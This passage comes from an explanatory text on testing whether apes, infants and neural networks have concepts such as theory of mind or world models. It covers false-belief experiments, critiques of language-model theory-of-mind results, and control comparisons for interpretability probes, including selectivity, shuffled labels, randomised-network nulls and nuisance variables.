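Heyes had also suggested specific ways the infants might have succeeded without mind-reading. For example, the opaque blindfold may have distracted the infants who were familiar with it, so they missed the toy's removal and looked left because they thought it was still there. If so, the two groups should differ in what they watch while the object moves. Kano and colleagues checked this in the apes and found no difference. They also used cloth that was unusual in the apes' surroundings and had the same person give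 the same demonstration to both groups, which dealt with two of Heyes's other suggestions.

Perner and Ruffman's rule fails this test in its original form. Both groups watched the same film, so a rule that uses only the actor's movements predicts the same looks from both. But a sceptic can rewrite the rule to say that agents search for an object where it was when they last had a clear line of sight to it, and add that an ape can learn which barriers block one. The new rule makes the same prediction as mind-reading here, and Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't exclude it.

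The rewritten rule has to explain how an ape predicts what somebody else will do from what it could see itself. The infant researchers cite Penn and Povinelli, among others, for the view that even the simplest account of this step includes some understanding of seeing. The rule can also still fail. A mirror lets people see things outside their direct line of sight, and Kano and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors as evidence against the line-of-sight account. A sceptic could then add mirrors to the rule. After enough additions, the rule would make the same predictions as a concept of seeing in every case, and it is hard to say what the two sides would still disagree about.

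Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have offered a rival explanation that is easier to test. They propose a minimal form of mind-reading that records where an agent last encountered an object. A creature with this system could pass all the tests above, but supporters of the explanation predict that it would go wrong when an agent mistakes one object for another, as when a person takes one twin for the other. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on such cases next.

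### "It is only statistics"

People often dismiss a neural network's success by describing what the network is made of. Boge gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024). In a 2020 competition, it was as accurate as laboratory measurement in two-thirds of test cases, yet two experts described it as "just" a very well-engineered combination of recent ideas. Boge agrees that such networks are, in a way, just statistical models fitted to data, but adds that a human body is in the same sense just a very complex molecule.

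"It is only statistics" is true of every network that learns by statistical fitting, whether the network passes or fails a test, so no score can refute it. It is also consistent with the claim that a network has a concept, since the fitting may or may not have produced one.

"It is a set of heuristics" is closer to a hypothesis. Researchers have identified specific heuristics, rules of thumb that work only in some cases, in the Othello network. But without a limit on their number, heuristics can fit any list of results, if necessary with one rule per result. Boge proposes that networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like concepts but fail under certain circumstances, in ways that reveal them to be proxies. Unless someone specifies those circumstances for a particular network, the proposal fits any mix of successes and failures.

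### The false-belief dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of two tests that psychologists use with children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5, the best of the models he tested, assigned a 99 per cent probability to Sam believing that the bag held chocolate, and 98 per cent to John thinking that the cat was in the basket. Kosinski compared this performance to that of nine-year-olds. He argued that either such models have a theory of mind or psychologists must reconsider the tests they use on children.

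Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed each of two stories in four ways that should change the answer. Each altered story had two prompts, one about what the character believes and one about what the character loves eating or where he will look. One possible explanation for the model's answers was that it had learned a pattern from many similar stories, in which a character expects to find a thing where it isn't. That pattern gives a wrong answer to all eight altered stories.

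| Change to the story | Answer the pattern gives | Its probability, belief prompt | Its probability, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
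| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | first container | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | first container | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first container | 99% | 54% |

In 15 of the 16 cases, the model's preferred answer matched the pattern. It could easily have done otherwise, so this is good evidence that the pattern accounts for these answers. It doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 fails in general, because Ullman selected the stories from a larger number of attempts. The one exception also shows how fragile the answers were. Ullman first reported it as another failure, but later traced that failure to an accidental double space in the prompt.

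The dispute has since extended to the tests themselves, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) examines. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 collection of tests on which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language. But the collection drew on published tests that were probably in GPT-4's training data. In other research, large models including GPT-4 passed the original form of a harder test, about beliefs concerning beliefs, but did not always pass reworded versions. Researchers still disagree about whether models succeed on stories that are new to them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores don't show how later models perform.

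### Should failures count for more than successes?

Ullman argues that they should, and compares the case to a machine that supposedly multiplies. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then completely fails on 213 × 261. Nobody should average these results into a score of 99 per cent, because the failure suggests that the machine has no general method. Applied to the stories, the argument has four premises:

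1. A model with a general ability will still succeed after changes that leave the principle intact.
2. The altered stories leave the principle intact.
3. A model without the ability could succeed on the familiar stories.
4. People are too ready to see minds in things, so researchers should begin with a strong presumption that the model has no theory of mind.

One objection to the first premise is that people who can multiply also get 213 × 261 wrong, especially in their heads. A single failure could be a slip, but slips would tend to vary, and nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors were the ones the pattern predicts. Human error rates on the same stories would be a useful comparison, but Ullman reports no human scores and relies on readers to see the right answers.

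The second premise is doubtful for some of the stories. A model may fail the story about the cat on the basket because it doesn't understand the word "on", and Ullman accepts that the error could come from poor understanding of the scene. A researcher can check by asking the model where the cat is and whether John can see it. If the model answers those questions correctly but still gets John's belief wrong, it is much more likely that the problem is with reasoning about beliefs.

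The argument depends mostly on the third premise, but that premise supports the slightly different conclusion that altered stories deserve extra weight whether the model passes or fails them. Suppose a model with a theory of mind is right on 90 per cent of all stories, while a model repeating the pattern is right on 90 per cent of familiar stories and 5 per cent of altered ones. A success on a familiar story then favours neither explanation. A failure on an altered story favours the pattern by 9.5 to 1 (0.95/0.1), but a success favours theory of mind by 18 to 1 (0.9/0.05). If GPT-3.5 had passed the altered stories, each pass would therefore have been stronger evidence than each failure was.

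Given the fourth premise, it is unclear what could overturn the presumption. Ullman expects that future models may pass both the classic tests and the variations, but holds that one could still deny that they have a theory of mind while trusting the tests with children. People judge minds partly by how behaviour comes about, so a recorded "have a nice day" doesn't call for a reply. Models also receive far more text than children do, and developers can train them on any published set of variations. These are good reasons to discount a pass. But if a sceptic discounts every pass and counts every failure, the stories can no longer test the sceptic's view. Ullman thinks that machines could in principle have a theory of mind, so some evidence must be able to show it. For example, a sceptic who looks to the model's inner workings could specify that altering its internal record of what Sam has seen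 should alter its answer about Sam.

### "The ability was there but not elicited"

Supporters of the claim that a model has a concept can protect it just as thoroughly. Each time the model fails a test, they can say that it has the ability but the test did not bring it out.

Sometimes they are right. The infant blindfold experiment used a film like one from an earlier looking test with two-year-olds. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three unsuccessful attempts to replicate that earlier test. In one, only about half the children looked where the actor was about to reach, even when predicting this required no understanding of her beliefs. A test that children fail for such a basic reason can't show that they don't understand beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers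 and adults*, a 2025 study by many laboratories, reported that 703 adults' eye movements clearly differed depending on whether the actor knew something. The results for 521 toddlers were less conclusive.

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, similarly argues that behavioural failure alone doesn't show that a neural network lacks a world model. Studies of the internals of networks trained on tasks like Othello suggest that they have robust world models, while behavioural tests cast doubt on this. According to the paper, anyone who claims that a world model is absent must either examine the network's internals or give reasons to think that the test fully elicited what the network can do. The paper proposes a protocol that combines evaluation with elicitation.

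A failed prediction can indeed always be due to a supporting assumption, but this view leaves unclear what result would count against a world model. Looking inside the network may not provide such a result, because if a probe finds nothing, a defender can say that the information is there in a format the probe can't read. It is no easier to establish that an ability has been fully elicited, because there is always another prompt to try. A protocol can refute the claim only if it has a stopping point, so both sides need to agree beforehand on the prompts, any extra training and the score that will count as failure. They also need evidence that the procedure can bring out an ability in a model known to have it.

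Elicitation can also make a model succeed where it would otherwise have failed. If a researcher shows a model 50 solved false-belief stories before asking about a new one, the model may pick up a pattern from the examples. The researcher can measure this effect by giving the same examples to a model that lacks the ability. Trying many prompts and reporting only the best score also inflates the result.

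Animal researchers have turned this defence into a prediction and tested it. In earlier goggles experiments, chimpanzees took account of what a masked person could see when they were trying to steal food from her, but not when they were following her gaze. Perhaps competition brings out the ability. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) tested pet dogs in both settings. The dogs learned that one of two tunnels held a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. During the test, they couldn't see either screen from where they started.

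In the cooperative test, 32 dogs watched an experimenter look through a tunnel towards a bucket. They followed her gaze about equally whether or not she could see the bucket. In the competitive test, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food while she hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. They showed no preference for the food she couldn't see. Two other results make forgetfulness and indifference less likely explanations. When the dogs in the cooperative test wanted to watch the experimenter themselves, 23 of the 32 went first to the transparent screen. The dogs in the competitive test took longer to steal when she was in the room.

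So competition did not produce evidence for the claim in dogs. Lonardo and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have been unsuitable, because the tunnels were unfamiliar and nobody stopped the dogs from eating both treats. They suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If the dogs then took account of what the experimenter could see, lack of motivation would no longer explain their failure when the screens were hidden.

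### Who bears the burden of proof

Both sides in these disputes want their view accepted until someone disproves it. *Chimpanzee minds* attributes the popular assumption that animals can mind-read to folk psychology, which treats certain behaviour as a sign that others also think about minds. Ullman cites the same human tendency as a reason to assume that machines can't mind-read until shown otherwise. The workshop paper places the burden of proof on people who deny that a model has a world model, whereas Halina holds that sceptics' alternative explanations need evidence of their own.

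The choice of default hypothesis sets the starting odds, but it doesn't change how far a given result should move them. Suppose one researcher starts at 1,000 to 1 against the model having the concept, and another starts at even odds. They will come to agree if they run enough tests that distinguish the hypotheses. If the available tests can't do that, both researchers will keep their starting odds, and arguing over the burden of proof won't settle their disagreement.

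The burden of proof also depends on the claim. The stories and the answers are enough to show that GPT-3.5 failed these stories. Saying that GPT-3.5 has no theory of mind is a claim about the model, and it requires a severe test, as does saying that the model has one.

### Bounding a hypothesis

To make a vague explanation testable, its supporters have to state the heuristic, the information it uses and the cases in which it must give wrong answers. For the popcorn stories, the heuristic might be "a character believes whatever the label says". It uses only the wording of the label, so it must give wrong answers whenever the character can't read the label or has better information, as in Ullman's four altered bag stories. GPT-3.5 gave the label's answer to every prompt but one of the eight, the prompt about what Sam loves eating when the bag was transparent, so the heuristic does not fully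 explain even these few answers.

A supporter could reasonably add a second heuristic for transparent bags, but would then have to test it on new stories, perhaps with glass jars or open boxes. To avoid adjusting the heuristics to fit the new stories, the supporter can write them as a short program and finalize it before anyone writes those stories. A program with a separate entry for every old story won't produce predictions for the new ones. If the supporter can't write the program because nobody has decided what information it may use, there is no hypothesis to test yet.

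The concept claim needs the same treatment. It might be that the model tracks what each character has seen, read or heard, and bases its answers on this. The researcher can then write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character can see into the container. Like the word-count baseline, the label heuristic gets exactly one story in each pair right. A model that tracks what characters know should get both right in most pairs, say at least 80 per cent. The claim's defenders can choose the prompts and try them on other stories, if they fix them before the test. If the model then gets both stories right in only a tenth of the pairs, they must give up the claim as written.

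## Comparison conditions for probes

Researchers can train a probe that reads a language model's activations and labels each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, with about 97 per cent accuracy. The model may represent parts of speech, but there are other possible explanations for the score. The probe may have memorised each word's usual label, or the input words may contain enough information to predict the label before the model processes them. To test these explanations, researchers train another probe under changed conditions and compare the scores. Five kinds of comparison are common.

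| Comparison | Rival explanation | Can it score well? | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random label for each word | The probe memorised a label for each word | Yes, if the words recur | Memorising alone would have been difficult |
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from label frequencies or a faulty procedure | Seldom | The activations carry some information about the property |
| A probe on the raw input | The input already had the property in readable form | Yes | The network changed the property's format |
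| An untrained network | The network's layout produces the score without training | Yes | Training added something |
| A nuisance variable | The probe reads something that merely accompanies the property | Yes | That variable alone does not explain the score |

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe could learn by memorising. They used the language model ELMo and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They assigned each distinct word one of these tags at random, with common tags more likely, and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. They call predicting these labels a control task.

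ELMo can't have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after its training. A probe can still do well by recognising each word from its activations and remembering the word's tag. Its best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in its training texts, since nothing about a new word reveals its random tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

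They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with "hidden" units between input and output. On ELMo's first layer, they got these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large multilayer probe was also nearly 93 per cent accurate on random tags, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 reduced its accuracy on random tags by 12 points but hardly affected its accuracy on the real ones, which suggests that most of the units were unnecessary for the real task.

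Selectivity depends on what a probe is able to memorise, so it doesn't show whether the probe actually memorised its answers. The large multilayer probe could memorise well, but it may still have extracted real grammatical information from ELMo.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, probes had to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word. A multilayer probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. Remembering one of three rules may be easier than finding the right word in a long sentence, so this result doesn't mean that ELMo's activations contain no information about sentence structure.

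According to Hewitt and Liang, only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, using a method that extracts a property by prompting the language model, without a separate classifier on the activations. The method got 74.48 per cent of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

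Control accuracy depends on the activations a probe reads as well as on the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the random tags from ELMo's first layer but only 65.2 per cent from its second, apparently because the second layer makes it harder to tell which word is which. Selectivity therefore also depends on both the probe and the activations. Comparing selectivity on the same activations can show that one probe memorises more easily than another, but a single selectivity figure is weak evidence about what the network represents.

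A control task also has to randomise whatever the probe might memorise. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to follow 12 concepts through the training of two language models. For parts of speech, they assign a random label to each word. Some other concepts measure how often two or three pieces of text occur in a row, so they assign a random value to each pair or triple. Random values for single words would not have tested whether the probe had memorised the pairs or triples.

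### Should researchers weaken their probes?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues object that a better probe gives a better estimate of the information present. Their paper, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared the information in sentences and activations.

Their argument starts from the mutual information H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is now the property and Y the activations. Researchers can't calculate H(X|Y) directly. But a probe's average error on new examples, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(X|Y) in the long run, so the information in the activations is at least H(X) minus this error. Suppose the property has two equally common values, which makes H(X) one bit. If a linear probe has an error of 0.6 bits, the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the property. If a multilayer probe gets the error down to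 0.2 bits, they contain at least 0.8, so choosing the weaker probe would make the estimate worse.

This objection is right if the claim is about the amount of information. But activations never hold more information than the input, so we learn little from such a claim about what the network has achieved. A researcher who claims that the network has put the property into an easily readable form has to limit the probe's strength, because a strong enough probe could do the conversion itself. The two sides are answering different questions, so a study can report both a strong probe's estimate of the information and a simple probe's accuracy.

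In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose a measure that accounts for the probe's complexity. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations, including bits for the probe as well as for its errors. A long list of random tags takes many bits to send even if a probe reproduces it perfectly. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiments with a multilayer probe of low selectivity, and report that their measure does not require researchers to tune the probe first.

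### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also shuffle the labels, which completely breaks their link to the examples. This tests whether the probe's score could come from how common each label is or from a mistake in the procedure that inflates scores.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a comparison for networks that process sequences of symbols. In one task, Parity, the network must track whether a running count is odd or even. The researchers gave each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence. This preserved any tendency for certain labels to occur at certain positions, but made the labels unrelated to the symbols.

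| Task | Score from position alone | Shuffled labels, average scores | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.5000 | 0.4980 to 0.5020 | 0.9997 to 1.000 |
| Dyck (nested brackets) | 0.2423 | 0.2415 to 0.2432 | 1.000 |
| S₃ (reorderings of three objects) | 0.1771 | 0.1747 to 0.1788 | 0.9383 at worst |

The probes trained on shuffled labels score what position alone would give them, so the activations carry information about the real labels. *Refit the Probe* calls this a test of selectivity, after Hewitt and Liang, but their test controls for a kind of memorising that this one doesn't. They give each word a fixed random tag, so a probe that memorises the tag for "dog" can use it when "dog" occurs in a new sentence. With shuffled sequences, nothing a probe memorises helps on new ones, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at the baseline. A probe can therefore beat shuffled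 labels by a wide margin and still have near-zero selectivity by Hewitt and Liang's measure.

Shuffled labels are most useful for deciding how large a difference must be to count. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 language models for whether a sentence is grammatical. Their probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They count a probe as successful only if it does significantly better than probes with shuffled labels, and by at least 5 per cent.

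Li and Kim based the 5 per cent on a further control. The sentences "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are identical before the verb, so a probe that reads the activations for the word before the error should learn nothing about grammaticality. Across the sets of sentences they tested, probes at that position scored within 3 per cent of the shuffled-label result. In some pairs the earlier words can differ too, and if those differences had revealed which sentence was grammatical, these probes could have scored well. The control therefore tests for a flaw in the sentences that shuffling the labels can't detect.

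### A probe on the raw input

Even a selective probe that easily beats shuffled labels may be reading something that was in the input all along. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make this possibility central to their definition of a learned world model. They start from the equation

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

where w is the state of the world, α turns that state into the network's input, f is the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and g is the probe. The function φ picks out the simplified state that the network is supposed to represent. In Othello, w is a game in progress, α writes down its moves and φ lists what is on the 64 squares. The equation holds if reading the squares from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. Since networks are rarely perfect, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation.

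Without further conditions, every network would meet this definition, because a researcher could choose any function g, however complicated, and call its output the simplified state. So the researcher must choose both g and φ from a class of simple functions named beforehand. For g, this is often the class of linear functions, while φ may only need to be easy for people to understand, as the contents of a board are.

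Under their most important condition, a world model counts as learned only if no function h, as simple as g, gets the same result directly from the input. If g is linear, for example, no linear function of the input can get that result. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the input. If that probe does as well as the one on the activations, the network needn't have contributed anything.

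This comparison can score surprisingly well. Suppose a network's input for each word is a list of how often other words occur near it. These counts already contain the rough linear model of countries and capitals mentioned earlier, so finding that geography in the activations wouldn't show that the network had learned it. The relations appear as directions when the counts are compressed, using standard algebra, into a much shorter list of numbers. "GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation", which introduced a well-known method for representing words as lists of numbers, reported compressed counts as a baseline, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe them as remarkably close to GloVe.

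Compressing the counts makes the comparison fairer because the original list has one count for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000. A linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels for 1,000 cities, even random ones, so a good fit to those cities would show nothing. Compressing the counts and testing the probe on new cities both guard against this.

A similar problem can arise with measurements over time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which implies that a long enough series of readings of one quantity usually contains the state of the whole system that produced it, in a smoothly distorted form. A network that predicts the next reading may therefore seem to have reconstructed the system's hidden state when its input already contained a reconstruction.

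Taken literally, the condition on the input is too weak to show learning. Suppose a network's input is the positions of two switches, and the property is whether both are in the same position. No linear probe can read this property directly from the input, because it depends on the combination of the two positions. But if the input first passes through a layer of enough nonlinear units with random weights, a linear probe on that layer can usually read it. The property then meets the condition without any training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a comparison with a random function as an extra, in case the input and the activations differ greatly in size, but this example shows that the comparison is necessary whenever the claim is about learning.

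Two further conditions concern the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model emergent if no equally simple function can read it from the network's output. For example, finding a representation of a review's tone would be unsurprising in a network built to report that tone. They call a world model causal if it also helps determine some aspect of the output, which researchers test by intervening on the activations.

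### Untrained networks

A probe may succeed because the network's architecture, even without training, passes on or mixes the input in ways that suit the probe. Running the probe on an untrained network tests this explanation. Random layers can preserve a lot of information, as in the Othello network, so this baseline is often hard to beat. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 96.6 per cent of the real tags right from ELMo's second layer, and 96.3 per cent from a version in which the layers that combine words with their context were untrained.

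Training those layers seems to have made almost no difference to accuracy, but control accuracy was 75.7 per cent for the untrained version and 65.2 per cent for the trained second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained version rely more on recognising individual words, while training produces representations closer to parts of speech. The untrained version still had a selectivity of 20.6, so a positive selectivity doesn't show that training contributed anything.

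A single untrained network is a poor baseline because another set of random weights might have given a different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing against many untrained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion.

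The proposed test applies the whole analysis to the trained network and to a set of randomised networks, the nulls. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of nulls)

The extra 1 stands for the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be just one more draw from the same set as the nulls. With 99 nulls, each of the 100 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained network would do so one time in 100. If none of the nulls scores at least as high as the trained network, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If three do, p = 4/100 = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five do, p = 6/100 = 0.06, and the researcher can't reject the null hypothesis.

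With 99 nulls, p cannot be lower than 0.01, which can make a test impossible to pass. Suppose a researcher tests each of a network's 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 to limit false positives from multiple tests. The threshold becomes about 0.004, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 nulls. The researcher could instead take the best layer's score from every network, trained or not, and compare only those scores. This is a single test, so 99 nulls are enough.

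The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. If the trained network beats all 99 nulls, the p-value is 0.01 whether it beats them slightly or by 30 points, so a report should also include the margin.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three properties, including sentiment and part of speech in BERT, using 100 randomised networks for each. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The advantage over the randomised networks grew towards the later layers, so the test may have missed a modest effect because it used only 1,000 sentences. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of a word's grammar can be predicted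 from the word alone, and random layers preserve that information.

The third test concerned geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that linear probes can read the locations of places from language models, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg commented that more work was needed to show that the models had learned them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised everything except its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each piece of text. A linear probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The probe did slightly better after the trained layers than after the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the typical spread among the nulls.

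There is very strong evidence that Pythia's layers improve on random ones, but much of the geography was already in the embeddings. Whether that part counts as learned depends on what the researcher regards as the input. The embeddings are themselves a product of training, and a probe given only the identity of each token would have little basis for predicting the location of a new place name. The model has therefore learned a good deal of geography relative to the text, although its layers have added only a little to what the embeddings contain.

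Which null hypothesis a researcher tests therefore depends on what they randomise, and some choices don't suit linear probes. The same paper lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. A rotation mixes all the activations, so it makes sense for testing whether individual neurons stand for a property. But a linear probe trained on rotated activations can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights, so it will normally score the same as before, and the researcher won't be able to reject the null.

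### Nuisance variables

A nuisance variable tends to accompany the property without being part of it. If a probe could get its score from the nuisance variable alone, the researcher has to find out how high a score that variable alone would allow.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurs. The paper uses two controls to address this. The "origin" control gives all states from the same position one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. The "within-position" control keeps each position's real success rate but shuffles the labels among the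 states there.

The within-position control represents the rival explanation more closely than the origin control does. If position is very easy to read from the activations but only weakly predicts success, the origin control would score highly even if the real probe did not use position. With the within-position control, a probe can gain only as much from position as the real success rates allow.

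The paper reports AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. All 50 main probes scored higher than their within-position controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their scores, although some other nuisance variable might.

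*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) used a wider range of comparisons. The study tested whether models that answer questions about videos represent "readiness", meaning that the frames received so far contain the evidence for the answer. The researchers trained linear probes to tell ready clips from unready ones. They took the correct labels from existing records of when the evidence appears, not from the models' answers.

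Elapsed time was an obvious nuisance variable. If all the clips labelled "not ready" come from before the evidence, a rule based only on elapsed time reaches an AUROC of 0.950. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took "not ready" clips from both before and after the evidence, that rule's AUROC fell to 0.527, while the AUROC of the probe on their main model fell only from 0.919 to 0.874. If the probe had relied mostly on elapsed time, its AUROC should have fallen much further.

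Their test of seven models, with clips from both sides of the evidence, gave these results:

| What the score comes from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.733 to 0.905 |
| Picture data before the language model's first layer | 0.579 to 0.683 |
| Brightness, contrast and motion | 0.576 to 0.659 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.514 to 0.651 |
| Elapsed time | 0.527 |
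| Activations, with shuffled labels | 0.467 to 0.506 |
| The end of the prompt before the first layer | 0.500 |

The figures for brightness, contrast and motion also cover other ways of choosing the clips. The picture data is the strongest of these comparisons, and each model's activations outperform it.

### Controls fixed at 0.500

The last row of the table is exactly 0.500 because, before the first layer, the end of the prompt is the same for every clip that goes with a question, so no probe can use it to tell the clips apart. Ben-Ami and colleagues write that this control "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own". They contrast it with baselines that can carry signal, such as the picture data, which differs between clips and could have scored as well as the activations. On a benchmark where questions differ in how many pieces of evidence they need, the number of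 pieces needed alone predicts readiness with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70.

Shuffled labels can still carry signal. In one data set, ready clips were more common in some sources than in others. Shuffling the labels within groups preserved this difference, so a probe that detected the source could still do better than chance, and the shuffled score was 0.578. The probe's score of 0.827 on that data set is therefore less impressive than it would be if the shuffled score were 0.500.

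A comparison can still be useful when the baseline's score is fixed at 0.500, because the tested probe is free to do better, as with the word-count baseline. Ben-Ami and colleagues took two questions about the same video and two clips, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions, and paired both questions with both clips. Each clip therefore appears once with the question it has evidence for and once with the other, so anything that depends only on the video, including brightness, motion and elapsed time, must score exactly 0.500. The tested probe scored 0.727 across 1,208 such sets. Changing only the question reversed its ranking in 66.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a probe that ignored the video.

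The unprocessed end of the prompt only provides a baseline for guessing, which shuffled labels already provide. The crossed questions test a more serious alternative explanation, that the probe's output doesn't depend on the question and perhaps only reflects whether something noticeable is on the screen. They rule out this explanation for any feature of the video, including features nobody has thought to measure.

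Running a control whose correct score is already known can also reveal mistakes. In another data set, Ben-Ami and colleagues used identical frames with two questions, one ready and one not, so a probe on the picture data should score at chance, an AUROC of 0.500. Their usual train-test split could put one copy of the frames in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then learned "ready" for certain frames and was tested on the same frames with the opposite label. Its AUROC was 0.069, as far from chance as 0.931. Keeping both copies in the same set brought it back to 0.500.

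Even with crossed questions, a probe could plausibly be detecting that the things a question mentions are visible rather than that the frames settle the answer, because what needs to be visible also changes with the question. Ben-Ami and colleagues provide some evidence against this. The probes scored at least 0.733 in all seven models even when the unready clips came from immediately before the evidence, when many of those things were probably already in view. A more direct test would use pairs of clips in which everything the question mentions is visible throughout, but the decisive event happens in only one.

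## Separating what the model knows from what the probe learns

Suppose a network only stored a list of Othello moves. A strong enough probe could still identify the contents of every square, because the moves determine the board and a probe trained on the correct board states could learn to replay the game. Beating a shuffled-label baseline wouldn't rule this out, since the stored moves carry information about the board. Researchers have tested this explanation by editing a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They have also given the same text a different meaning and retrained the probe to see whether it does just as well.

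### Probing the Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues generated 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. They represented each game as a sequence of tokens, one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and trained a network only to predict the next token. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for the untrained network.

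To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network receives only the moves, so it couldn't have memorised the answers for sequences that weren't in its training data.

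They then trained linear probes, and multilayer probes with one hidden layer, to say whether each square was empty, black or white.

| Probe | Squares wrong, untrained network | Squares wrong, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 to 28.9% | 20.4 to 23.1% |
| Multilayer | 25.4 to 26.4% | 1.7 to 11.3% |

The multilayer probe could not recover the board from the untrained network's activations, even though these also contain some information about the moves. This is evidence that training added something, but that may have been a clearer record of the moves, from which a multilayer probe could compute the board.

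Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how accurately a program could predict the board from such a record without computing which discs flip. For each square, the program received whether anyone had played there, who had, and how long ago. It got 80 per cent of squares right, and a linear predictor using the record got 76 per cent. Garg's linear probe on the network got 74.5 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

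Garg's multilayer probe got 89 per cent. To express this relative to the record, Garg calculates

share recovered = (probe's accuracy − accuracy from the record) / (1 − accuracy from the record)

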